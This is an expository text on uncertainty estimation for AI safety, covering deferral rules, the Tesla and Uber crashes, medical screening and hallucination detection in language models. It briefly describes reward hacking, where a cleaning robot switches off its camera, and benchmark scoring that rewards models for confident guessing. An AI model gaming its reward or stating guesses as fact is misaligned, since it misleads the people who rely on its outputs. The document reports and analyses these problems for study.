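On the artificial data, the ensemble was better with 30 examples and dropout was better with 50. On energy efficiency, dropout was better with 50 examples and the ensemble was better with 200. On concrete strength, neither was clearly better even with 500. These tests used small networks and no deliberate shift, so they don't overturn Ovadia and colleagues' results on large image sets. But somebody with 200 patient records can't assume that the method that works best on a million photographs will also work best for her.

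A single comparison can also mislead when one method is better on average. With 50 examples of the artificial data, dropout's average score was 0.192 and the ensemble's was 0.206, where lower is better. The scores varied so much between training sets that dropout would beat the ensemble only about 73% of the time if each method were tested once on its own random training set.

Calibration was just as hard to measure. With 50 training examples, the coverage of dropout's 90% intervals had a standard deviation of nearly 5 percentage points across training sets. For SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights a network passes through late in training, the standard deviation was 17 points.

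## The argument that uncertainty estimates make systems safer

Calibration matters for safety because people and programs act on a model's probabilities. A carmaker might use them to decide when a car should brake, and a hospital to decide which scans a specialist should see. Gal made this argument in the opening chapter of his 2016 thesis, and it has changed little since. Gillis and Trappenberg likewise argued in 2026 that people may never question a wrong answer given with 95% confidence, but that a model that reports high uncertainty gives them a chance to intervene.

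### Gal's examples

Gal starts with a website that identifies dog breeds from photographs. If somebody uploads a picture of a cat, a network trained only on dogs will still name a breed. Gal would accept an answer, as long as it came with a warning that the picture was unlike the training data. Misidentifying a breed harms nobody, so he moves on to settings where a similar mistake could kill people or destabilise a market.

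A physician choosing a drug often relies on an expert's confidence in their analysis of the patient's records. That expert may use software that looks for cancer in MRI scans. Given a scan unlike any in its training data, the software may make an unreasonable suggestion, which may sway the expert. If the software also reported its confidence, the expert would know when a suggestion was only a guess.

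In many self-driving systems, networks interpret the camera images, and fixed rules then choose the action. A rule against steering left when a cyclist is on the left is useless if the network misses the cyclist. Gal suggests giving the rules the network's confidence as well as its answer, so the car can alert the driver to take over.

Gal's last examples are critical systems, such as nuclear power plants and high-frequency trading. Engineers can formally verify a rule-based program before they use it, but he notes that they can't do this for a learned one. He suggests treating uncertain outputs as special cases. The system could pass them to a person, or run a fast, simple model on every input and a slower, more elaborate one only where the simple model is uncertain.

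Gal calls this AI safety, but says he uses the term differently from most researchers. They mainly study agents that learn from rewards, and try to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in how people reward it. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its camera. Gal considers supervised learning, where people supply the correct answers during training. The danger there is that the system gives a wrong answer to a new input.

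Gal's example of the other approach is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues published in June 2016. He draws the contrast a little too sharply, because one of that paper's five problems is distribution shift. The paper's example is a cleaning robot whose habits are safe in an office but dangerous on a factory floor. Like Gal, Amodei and his colleagues worry about systems that are both wrong and confident in unfamiliar conditions.

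"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" considers a wider range of statistical methods than Gal does. For instance, if only the mix of inputs changes and the right answer to each input stays the same, one can reweight the training data to match the new mix. The paper also discusses in more detail what should happen once a system detects unfamiliar conditions. The natural response is to ask a person, but the system may not know what to ask, and there may be no time to wait for an answer.

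### Passing uncertainty through a self-driving car

*Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, published by McAllister, Gal and colleagues in 2017, worked out the driving example in more detail. It divided a car's software into three layers. Perception identifies the objects around the car, prediction forecasts how they will move, and decision chooses what the car does.

In their main example, the car approaches a junction and its software detects an oncoming vehicle but misses that it is in the turning lane with its indicator flashing. If the perception layer passes on only its best guess, the prediction layer receives no sign that the vehicle may turn, and the car drives into the vehicle's path. If the perception layer passes on probabilities, the later layers can account for a possible mistake.

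Suppose the perception layer gives a 30% chance that a vehicle's indicator is flashing. The prediction layer gives a 90% chance that the vehicle will turn if its indicator is flashing and a 2% chance if it isn't. If the perception layer passes on only its best guess, "not flashing", the predicted chance of a turn is 2%. If it passes on the probabilities, the predicted chance is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.02, or about 28%, which is high enough to justify slowing down, even though the perception layer is no more accurate.

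Passing uncertainty through a system works only if every layer can accept probabilities as well as produce them. McAllister and colleagues preferred Bayesian deep learning to ensembles partly because, in their view, an ensemble's uncertainties don't necessarily combine meaningfully. The case for that preference looks weaker now, because deep ensembles later did better than Monte Carlo dropout under distribution shift, and a program can pass on the outputs of an ensemble's members as samples, just as it can with dropout passes.

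McAllister and colleagues presented a design without experiments. As far as they knew, nobody had studied how to predict other vehicles' movements from uncertain perceptions. They also acknowledged that passing on many samples might be too slow for a moving car, and that errors from the approximations in each layer could build up.

Too much uncertainty can also stop a car from moving. If the software ignores how other drivers react to the car, its forecast for 3 to 10 seconds ahead may give every part of the road some chance of being occupied. McAllister and colleagues point out that a car that minimised only the probability of a collision would never move, so somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

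### Five premises

Neither text lists its premises, but the argument needs five:

1. Harmful errors fall mostly on unfamiliar or ambiguous inputs.
2. The system's uncertainty estimate is high on those inputs.
3. The estimate reaches whatever makes the decision, whether that is a person or another program.
4. A safer fallback exists, and somebody or something uses it in time.
5. The system has the objective its designers intended, and its output reports what it actually predicts.

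The last premise falls outside Gal's scope. People choose a cancer detector's objective directly by labelling scans, and its training doesn't reward it for misreporting its predictions. Wrong objectives and false reports are a concern with other kinds of system, but the argument can fail at any of the other four premises even when a system has the right objective and doesn't misreport its predictions.

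Whether most harmful errors involve unfamiliar inputs depends on how common those inputs are. Suppose a system makes a million decisions, 1,000 of them in unfamiliar situations. If it is wrong in half of those and in 0.1% of the rest, it makes 500 errors in unfamiliar situations and 999 in familiar ones. Handing over every unfamiliar case would prevent only about a third of the errors.

Some of the other 999 would involve ambiguous inputs, such as blurred scans, which a good estimate of noise could identify. Others would be confident mistakes about ordinary cases. If the specialists who labelled the training scans consistently overlooked one type of tumour, the network would learn to overlook it too, and more scans labelled the same way would only make it more certain.

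The assumption that uncertainty is high on difficult inputs is also unreliable, because approximate posteriors can be overconfident in gaps between the data and calibration gets worse when the data distribution shifts. However, Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues, an Oxford group that included Gal, showed in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (2019) that every step of the argument can hold in a driving simulator.

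In one study, researchers trained Bayesian neural networks to steer from small greyscale images, then placed a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead of the car. For each image, they sampled networks from the approximate posterior and measured the share whose steering was close to the chosen angle. If fewer than 70% agreed, the car slowed down and alerted the operator. If fewer than 60% agreed, it braked and asked the operator to take control. It also slowed down if the mutual information was high.

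Averaging the networks' steering would be dangerous here. If half steer left around the obstacle and half steer right, the average course leads straight into it.

In unfamiliar conditions, the stopping rule raised the estimated probability of staying safe from 0% to 90%, with a margin of 5 percentage points. In familiar conditions, the car remained safe and never stopped to ask for help. These results are encouraging, but Michelmore and colleagues set the warning thresholds after watching how uncertainty rose as a car approached the obstacle. A car on a real road will meet hazards that were not used to set its thresholds. Braking was also a safe fallback in the simulation, but it may not be safe on a busy motorway.

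They also tested driving around a roundabout without the stopping rule. The Monte Carlo dropout controller scored perfectly in the weather it was trained in but failed badly in rain. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo kept the car safe in about 77% of runs across all weathers, compared with 91% for independent Gaussians. Michelmore and colleagues attributed the lower score to the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo controller's wide variance, which doesn't help a car steer, though it can help it decide when to stop.

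### When to hand over a decision

Deferral means handing a decision to a person or a fallback system when confidence is too low. How low is too low depends on the costs. Let p be the probability that the system is wrong, C the cost of an error, and H the cost of handing over to somebody who always gets it right. Acting alone costs p × C on average, so the system should hand over when

p × C > H, or equivalently p > H / C

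In 1957 the engineer C. K. Chow worked out a rule for when a machine that reads printed characters should ask for help. If an error is 1,000 times as bad as asking for help, the machine should ask whenever its estimated chance of error is above 0.1%. A machine that is 99.8% sure should therefore still ask, because its estimated chance of error is 0.2%.

If the person who takes over is wrong with probability q, and her errors are as serious as the system's, the threshold rises to H/C + q. When she is wrong 2% of the time, the threshold is 2.1%, so a system with a 1% chance of error should act alone. Here q is her error rate on the cases she receives, which may be harder than average.

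With a threshold as low as 0.1%, the system needs accurate probabilities very close to zero, which the usual measures of calibration hardly test. If it reports a 0.05% chance of error where the true rate is 1%, the gap is less than one percentage point, which would count as excellent calibration in most comparisons. But the system then acts alone at an average loss of 10 when it could have handed over at a loss of 1.

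The usual number of samples is also too small. Suppose 1% of the networks that fit the data predict a collision and the rest predict none. That is ten times the threshold, but there is about a 90% chance that ten randomly sampled networks would include none that predict a collision. With five samples, the chance is 95%.

To be 95% confident that a system errs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the cases it handles itself, evaluators need to see it handle about 3,000 such cases without an error. Those cases must be drawn from the conditions the system will face in use. The 5-percentage-point margin in the simulated driving test is 50 times as large as that 1-in-1,000 error rate.

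A low threshold also produces many false alarms. If the cases the system hands over have an average error probability of 0.5%, 199 in every 200 hand-overs are unnecessary. Handing over these cases is still worthwhile at these costs, provided that the person checks the 200th case as carefully as the first.

### The 2016 Tesla crash

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S hit the trailer of a truck turning across a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. He was using Autopilot, which controlled steering and speed but required his constant attention. Both Gal and McAllister et al. cite this crash. In their interpretation, the perception software confused the white side of the trailer with the bright sky and passed the error to later stages of the system. Gal suggests that a system that estimated its uncertainty in distinguishing the two could have alerted the driver.

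Tesla had similarly said that its system failed to detect the white trailer against a "brightly lit sky", according to the Cars.com article *Tesla Autopilot Crash Probe Report Released*.

*ODI Resume* (2017), the closing report from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes a more basic limitation. The car braked automatically only if its radar and camera systems agreed. The camera system had learned to recognise vehicles from pictures of their rear ends, and the suppliers had built the radar to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. Neither system was well suited to detecting the side of a trailer crossing the road.

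Other manufacturers' cars had the same limitation. NHTSA asked a dozen carmakers and several major suppliers, and none said their braking systems could handle crossing traffic. On a test track, neither a Tesla nor a Mercedes responded effectively to a crossing target.

Investigators at the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found no record that the car's systems had identified the truck. The images they recovered from the car did not show the crash, so they could not check how the truck had looked on camera. The sun was high and behind the car, and a witness said glare was not a problem. The evidence doesn't establish that the white trailer blended into a bright sky, though it could have.

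A better uncertainty estimate would not have been enough by itself. Suppose the camera system had given a 40% chance that the pale shape was a vehicle. The brakes would still have required confirmation from a radar that wasn't set up to detect crossing traffic. Engineers would have had to let an uncertain camera reading slow the car or alert the driver, and accept more false alarms. According to NHTSA, manufacturers designed their software to avoid braking unnecessarily.

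The driver was meant to take over if the system failed. NHTSA estimated that the truck should have been visible to him for at least seven seconds, during which a car at 74 mph travels about 230 metres. If hard braking slows the car by 7 metres per second every second, the car stops in about 80 metres. He therefore had roughly four and a half seconds to start braking in time.

But he was probably not watching. The car had detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds during 37 minutes of Autopilot use, and his last action was to raise the speed almost two minutes before the crash. He might still have responded to an alert. The car had warned him to hold the wheel seven times during the trip, and although six of those warnings escalated to a chime, he always responded before the second, louder one. An early warning about the truck might have saved him, but only if it left him enough time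 to look up, understand the danger and brake.

The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention. It also criticised Autopilot's design for letting the car driver stay disengaged for so long. In a later investigation, NHTSA found that Autopilot's controls still "did not sufficiently ensure driver attention". Its analysis included 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle in its path.

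### The 2018 Uber crash

In the Tesla crash, the software apparently never detected the truck. Two years later, on the evening of 18 March 2018, an experimental Uber car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The Uber car had detected her several seconds before the collision. The official account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

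The car's radar detected Herzberg about 5.6 seconds before impact, according to Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Uber in Crash Wasn't Designed to See Jaywalkers*. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then reclassified her several times. It did not identify a bicycle moving into the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*.

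The car was travelling at about 43 mph. At that speed, the same hard braking stops a car in about 26 metres, a distance it would otherwise cover in 1.4 seconds. For roughly four seconds after the radar detected Herzberg, the car could still have stopped.

A classification that keeps changing is a crude but useful sign of uncertainty. Investigators found that whenever the classification changed, Uber's software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It therefore lost the evidence that Herzberg was moving steadily across the road.

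Passing probabilities between the layers, as McAllister and colleagues proposed, would have preserved the uncertainty about what she was. It might not have saved her, because Uber's engineers had not designed the system to handle pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. If "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other object" each imply a path that misses the car, averaging over them also gives almost no chance of a collision, however uncertain the classification is. As with the alternating coin machine, none of the models under consideration was right.

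A rule to brake before hitting any object, whatever its type, could have avoided the need to classify the pedestrian. A contributor to the System Safety mailing list thread *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe* pointed out that the system may have had no such rule.

The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but a feature called action suppression then delayed braking for one second, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. The delay was meant to prevent extreme manoeuvres after false alarms, and it left about 0.2 seconds to brake. Braking hard as soon as the software predicted the collision would not quite have stopped the car, but would have cut its speed to about 15 mph when it hit her.

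Uber's engineers had reason to worry about false alarms, since a car that brakes hard unnecessarily can cause accidents and discomfort. But they also had commercial reasons to want a smooth ride. Streetsblog LA's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) cites reports that Uber had made its software less sensitive to unidentified objects and was hurrying to offer rides to paying passengers by the end of the year. The claim about sensitivity came from two anonymous sources. Under the deferral rule, a high penalty for unnecessary braking means that a collision must be more probable before the car acts.

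Uber relied on a human operator to intervene, but police determined that she had been watching a television programme. The NTSB's preliminary report, quoted by Streetsblog LA, states that Uber had not designed the system to alert the operator, but IEEE Spectrum later reported that the system did alert her as it suppressed the braking. Even by that account, she had about a second to respond, and she began braking only after the impact.

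People arguing for better uncertainty estimates more often cite the Tesla crash, but the Uber crash is a more useful example because the car's software had several seconds of conflicting classifications to work with. Better estimates would have helped there only if engineers had also changed how the car predicted paths, when it braked, and how it kept its operator's attention.

### How people respond to displayed uncertainty

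Gal's medical example assumes that the expert will use the software's reported confidence well. Umang Bhatt, Javier Antorán and Adrian Weller, who all worked at Cambridge, examined this assumption with a dozen colleagues in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2021). Their review draws on psychology and design as well as machine learning, and treats uncertainty as information that people affected by a system may need, much like an explanation of its decisions.

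They warn that people often misinterpret probabilities, and that the best way to present them depends on who is reading and why. A machine learning engineer may want a full distribution, while a patient may need a simple comparison of risks. Even a well-calibrated number can mislead readers, so developers have to test how people understand a display.

Two of the review's other authors, Yunfeng Zhang and Vera Liao, had tested confidence scores in 2020 with Rachel Bellamy. Participants used a model to help them judge whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Showing the model's confidence led participants to rely on it more when it was confident and less when it was not, as a designer would hope, but it didn't make their final decisions more accurate. The researchers suggested that for accuracy to improve, people also need to know something the model doesn't. In terms of the deferral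 rule, handing cases to a person helps only if the person's error rate on them is lower than the system's.

In 2013, Tove Helldin and colleagues tested fifty-nine Swedish drivers in a simulated self-driving car in snow. Some drivers saw a continuous display of how well the car could handle the conditions. Those drivers took control faster when they needed to, but they also spent more time looking away from the road. Helldin and colleagues saw this as a benefit, because drivers could do other things without giving up safety. It is a benefit only while the display is reliable. If the car fails to detect a hazard, as in Williston, a driver who has learned to wait for a warning is worse off.

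### Deferral in breast screening and driverless taxis

The best recent evidence for deferral comes from breast screening, where a specialist has far more time than a driver. In January 2025, Nora Eisemann and colleagues published results from 463,094 women at 12 screening sites in Germany. Their software labelled an examination normal if it predicted no cancer with high confidence. It also raised an alert if a radiologist judged an examination normal but the software had rated it highly suspicious. Radiologists judged the cases in between without a label from the software.

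Radiologists using the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and did not call back more women for further tests. The software's alerts led to 204 diagnoses. Radiologists also found 20 cancers among examinations that the software had confidently labelled normal, so it was useful that they still read those. The study wasn't randomised. Radiologists chose whether to use the software for each examination, so the researchers had to adjust for differences between the groups.

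A Swedish trial called MASAI randomised more than 100,000 women. For half of them, software scored each examination for its risk of cancer, and usually only the highest-risk examinations were read by two radiologists instead of one. Results published in 2025 showed 44% less reading work and 29% more cancers detected than with the standard two readings. Results reported in 2026 showed that 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women were diagnosed between screening rounds in the software group, compared with 1.76 in the other group, so the reduced reading had not led to more missed cancers.

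MASAI is strong evidence that software can direct human attention well, but it is weaker evidence about uncertainty estimates, because a risk score doesn't measure uncertainty. An obvious tumour gets a high score even though there is little uncertainty about it, and an unfamiliar scan could get a low score.

Driverless taxis have much less time to wait for help. When a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars treated the dark lights as four-way stops, but sometimes they also asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. By Waymo's own account, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that staff fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

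The deferral rule treats the downside of handing over as fixed, and that downside is small for one car at one dark junction. During the power cut, every car faced the same unfamiliar situation at once, so the downside of each hand-over grew with the number of cars waiting for an answer.

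## Confidence and error in language models

The deferral rule requires a probability of error. A program that reads scans can give each scan a score, but a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answers in sentences. Its false sentences, called hallucinations, can be as fluent as its true ones. The model computes probabilities for the words it writes, but a user wants to know how likely the claim is to be true.

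### Why the probability of a sentence misleads

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the question x and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole answer s is the product of these:

P(s | x) = P(s₁ | x) × P(s₂ | s₁, x) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂, x) × …

In a multiple-choice test the answer is a single token, such as A or B, so the token's probability can serve as the model's confidence. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) used this measure on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its answers an average probability of 0.96, 93% of them were right. At similar confidence, its predecessor, GPT-3.5, was right only 55% of the time.

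In free text, the same answer can be worded in many ways, and its probability is split among them. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, give the example of a model that is asked for the capital of France and assigns a probability of 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London". The model assigns 0.9 to Paris overall, but no more than 0.5 to any one string. The entropy is 1.36 bits over the strings but only 0.47 bits over the meanings.

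Length causes another problem, because every extra token shrinks the product of the token probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a thirty-token answer 0.04, even if they make the same claim. Many researchers therefore average the token log-probabilities instead of adding them. This assumes that long answers are no more uncertain than short ones, and Kuhn and colleagues point out that it has little theoretical justification.

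### SelfCheckGPT

One way around both problems is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, used this to check whole passages. They worked at the ALTA Institute, in the same Cambridge department as the Machine Learning Group. Their method needs only the text that a model produces, so it also works on commercial systems that hide their probabilities:

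1. Take the response to be checked.
2. Generate 20 more responses to the same prompt, with the random choice of tokens turned up so that they can differ.
3. For each sentence of the original, ask a language model whether each of the 20 responses supports it.
4. Score "yes" as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, then average. A score near 1 suggests that the sentence is false.

If 5 responses support a sentence, 13 don't and 2 give no clear result, its score is 14/20, or 0.7.

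Manakul and his co-authors also tried faster substitutes for step 3. One finds the word in the sentence that appears least often across the samples. Another uses a small classifier trained to detect contradictions between two texts.

For the test, GPT-3 wrote Wikipedia-style passages on 238 subjects, mostly people. Annotators judged all 1,908 sentences and found something false in 73% of them. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well a score picks out one kind of sentence. A perfect method gets 100, and random scoring gets roughly the percentage of sentences that are of that kind. The last column gives the correlation between each method's scores and human judgements of whole passages.

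| Method | Finding false sentences | Finding true sentences | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 73.0 | 27.0 | – |
| GPT-3's own token probabilities | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.57 |
| Rarest word | 85.6 | 58.5 | 0.65 |
| Contradiction classifier | 92.5 | 66.1 | 0.74 |
| Asking a language model | 93.4 | 67.1 | 0.78 |

The score of 93.4 is less impressive than it looks, because most of the sentences were false. On the harder task of finding entirely false sentences in passages that weren't false throughout, random scoring got 29.7 and the best version of SelfCheckGPT got 53.2.

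Manakul and colleagues also compared the sentences with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of the 20 samples. This raised the score on the harder task to 65.3 and the correlation to 0.86. A trustworthy outside source is therefore a better check than the samples, but for many questions one isn't readily available.

The best version also needs a lot of computation. A typical passage has eight sentences, so checking it against 20 samples takes 160 queries. With four samples the correlation was still 0.76, so the other 16 improve it very little.

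### Semantic entropy

SelfCheckGPT's score is a practical measure of agreement. Gal's research group at Oxford, which also had the problem of wording in view, used entropy instead. Kuhn and his co-authors introduced semantic entropy, the entropy of an answer's meaning, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published a larger study of it in Nature. The algorithm has four steps:

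1. Sample several answers to the same question from one model. The Nature study used ten.
2. Sort the answers into groups by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. Each new answer is compared with one member of every existing group, and starts a new group if it matches none. A second language model judges what implies what.
3. Estimate the probability of each group, P(c), by adding up the probabilities of its answers and rescaling so that the groups' totals sum to one. If the system hides its probabilities, use the share of the answers that fall in the group.
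4. Calculate the entropy over the groups, −Σ P(c) log₂ P(c).

Suppose somebody asks a model for the capital of Australia ten times and gets ten differently worded answers. Counted as strings, each has a share of 1/10, and the entropy is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, the highest possible for ten answers. But seven of them name Canberra, two name Sydney and one names Melbourne. The entropy over meanings is

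0.7 × 0.515 + 0.2 × 2.322 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 1.16 bits

If all ten had named Canberra in different words, the entropy over strings would still be 3.32 bits, but the semantic entropy would be zero.

The sorting is the least certain step. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of its results by hand and found that 92.7% were correct on one question set and 95.5% on another. In one case from the Nature study, a model sometimes dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998. The algorithm treated these as two meanings and raised a false alarm.

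Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on 400 questions from each of five sets, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and school arithmetic. They withheld any accompanying passages so that the models would make more mistakes. Their main measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Assigning confidence at random scores 0.5, and a perfect method scores 1.

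Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy scored 0.790 and entropy over strings 0.691. Semantic entropy therefore puts about one pair in five in the wrong order. A third method, which shows the model its own sampled answers and asks whether the best one is true, scored 0.698. It improved with model size and might catch up in more capable models. A classifier trained to predict errors from the model's internal state scored 0.687, and did worse on questions from a different set than the one it was trained on. Semantic entropy needs no such training, which is an advantage under distribution shift.

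Longer texts need an extra stage, because two biographies of the same person may mention different facts without disagreeing. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people. They split the biographies into 150 claims, generated questions that each claim might answer, and measured semantic entropy over new answers to those questions. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true.

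### Which errors sampling can catch

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are wrong and arbitrary. A model asked which protein a certain cancer drug targets may name the right variant on one run and a wrong one on the next, when only the random seed has changed.

Confabulations exclude errors that a model makes consistently. The model may have learned a common misconception from its training data, reason badly in the same way each time, or give false answers because training rewarded them. All ten samples can then give the same false answer, and the semantic entropy is zero. SelfCheckGPT also misses these errors. The AUROC of 0.790 covers every wrong answer, including consistent ones, so the method probably detects confabulations better than that. Because consistent errors can also have low entropy, a user who sees a low entropy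 can conclude only that the model would give the same answer again.

High entropy does not always indicate ignorance either. If ten people ask a model to name a river in France and each gets a different correct answer, the semantic entropy of the answers is 3.32 bits. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) derives semantic entropy as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty. All the samples come from one trained model with a single parameter setting, so they cannot reflect disagreement between settings, and all of the entropy counts as noise.

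Yet Farquhar and colleagues attribute the errors they detect to missing knowledge, which is fair for the questions they use. When a question has one right answer, a model whose training data lacked it will usually spread its probability over several answers. Under the standard split, this spread would count as noise, just as it did for the networks that all learned to give the glued coin 50%. Semantic entropy is a useful sign of ignorance as long as someone has checked that the question has only one answer.

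### What post-training does to calibration

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The result is called a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, often by reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of responses that people or automatic checks score highly.

Pre-training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the true next token. This is a proper scoring rule, so the expected penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones. Post-training usually has no such rule. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) gave an early and much-cited example of calibration worsening after post-training, with expected calibration error on multiple-choice questions rising from 0.7% in the base model to 7.4% in the post-trained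 model.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked whether calibration extends from single tokens to meanings. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They argue that a base model should be calibrated because training should correct consistent errors in confidence. Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%. It could lower its penalty by shifting some probability away from its most probable answer in all such cases, and long training ought to find such a simple improvement. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would help, but they assume that training finds all such adjustments.

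To make the adjustment, the model must be able to predict how its answer will probably turn out before it writes the first token. This gave Nakkiran and colleagues three predictions, which they tested in more than 650 experiments on models with up to 72 billion parameters:

- Base models that answer directly should be calibrated. Nearly all were, including very small ones.
- Models after reinforcement learning or similar training need not be. Many were overconfident. In one family, the base model and a version trained to imitate good answers were fairly well calibrated, while a version trained on pairs of better and worse answers was not.
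- Models that write out their reasoning before they answer need not be either, because they can't predict the result until they have worked it out. On mathematics problems, these were poorly calibrated.

Base models that reasoned were underconfident on mathematics. Suppose a model attempts a question 50 times and gets the right answer 30 times and various wrong answers the other 20. Its confidence is 60%, but if its most common answer is right on almost every question, its accuracy is close to 100%.

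The evidence on post-training is mixed. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found that training on preference pairs produced the worst calibration of the four methods it compared. But *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) compared Qwen3 models before and after post-training and found the post-trained ones better calibrated at every size and on all three of its confidence measures. Post-training covers many procedures, and Nakkiran and colleagues' theory does not imply that all of them harm calibration, so a developer has to measure the calibration of each model.

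Some of the calibration lost in post-training is easy to restore. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) rescales a post-trained model's confidence to match a base model's on questions where the two give the same answer. The method needs no answer key. It cut GPT-4o's calibration error from 21.2% to 7.0%, even though the base model came from another company and was small enough to run on a single machine. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) proposes a related method and warns that better calibration may lead users to trust answers that are still wrong.

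### Why tests reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain how a base model can be well calibrated and still hallucinate. They asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Suppose a base model has learned what birthdays look like but has never seen a particular person's birthday. If the model is calibrated, it gives each date a probability of about 1/365. When it writes an answer, it picks one date and states it as plainly as it would state Einstein's birthday, though it will be wrong about 364 times out of 365. The model's probabilities accurately reflect this uncertainty, but the written answer leaves them out.

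Kalai and colleagues also estimate how often such errors should happen. Facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't seen. Alan Turing found that the share of a sample made up of items seen exactly once is a good estimate of the probability that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proved an earlier version of this result that didn't include questions or the option of saying "I don't know".

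This applies only to base models. A program that answers from a fixed list and says "I don't know" to everything else never hallucinates. Post-training could move a model closer to that behavior, and Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, blame its limited progress on the way people score models.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none, so a model maximizes its expected score by always guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

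They propose to state a confidence threshold t in each question's instructions, and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so the expected score for answering is −1 if the model is 80% sure and +0.5 if it is 95% sure. This is the same as Chow's rule for character readers, with "I don't know" in place of asking for help.

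Alongside the paper, OpenAI published figures from SimpleQA that show how much the scoring can matter. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for language models.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with 1 point off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

A leaderboard that counts only right answers would put o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors.

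In November 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis released AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 6,000 questions that deducts a point for each wrong answer and none for declining. At its release, only three models scored above zero. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out the same month, answered 53% of the questions correctly, more than any earlier model. But it gave wrong answers to 88% of the rest instead of declining, a rate not much better than its rivals'.

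The arithmetic behind the incentives argument is correct, but it doesn't establish how much of the problem benchmarks cause. Developers can reward a model for declining to answer, regardless of what leaderboards measure, and the GPT-5 figures suggest that OpenAI had begun to do so. Raters may also prefer confident answers. A confidence threshold helps only if a model's confidence tracks how likely its answers are to be correct, so the proposal works best for models that are already well calibrated.

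### Agents that act over many steps

Developers now use language models as agents, which carry out a task over many steps by running programs, searching the web or sending messages. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 20 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time. An early mistake can also carry false information into later steps, and a confidence score on the final answer comes too late to prevent this.

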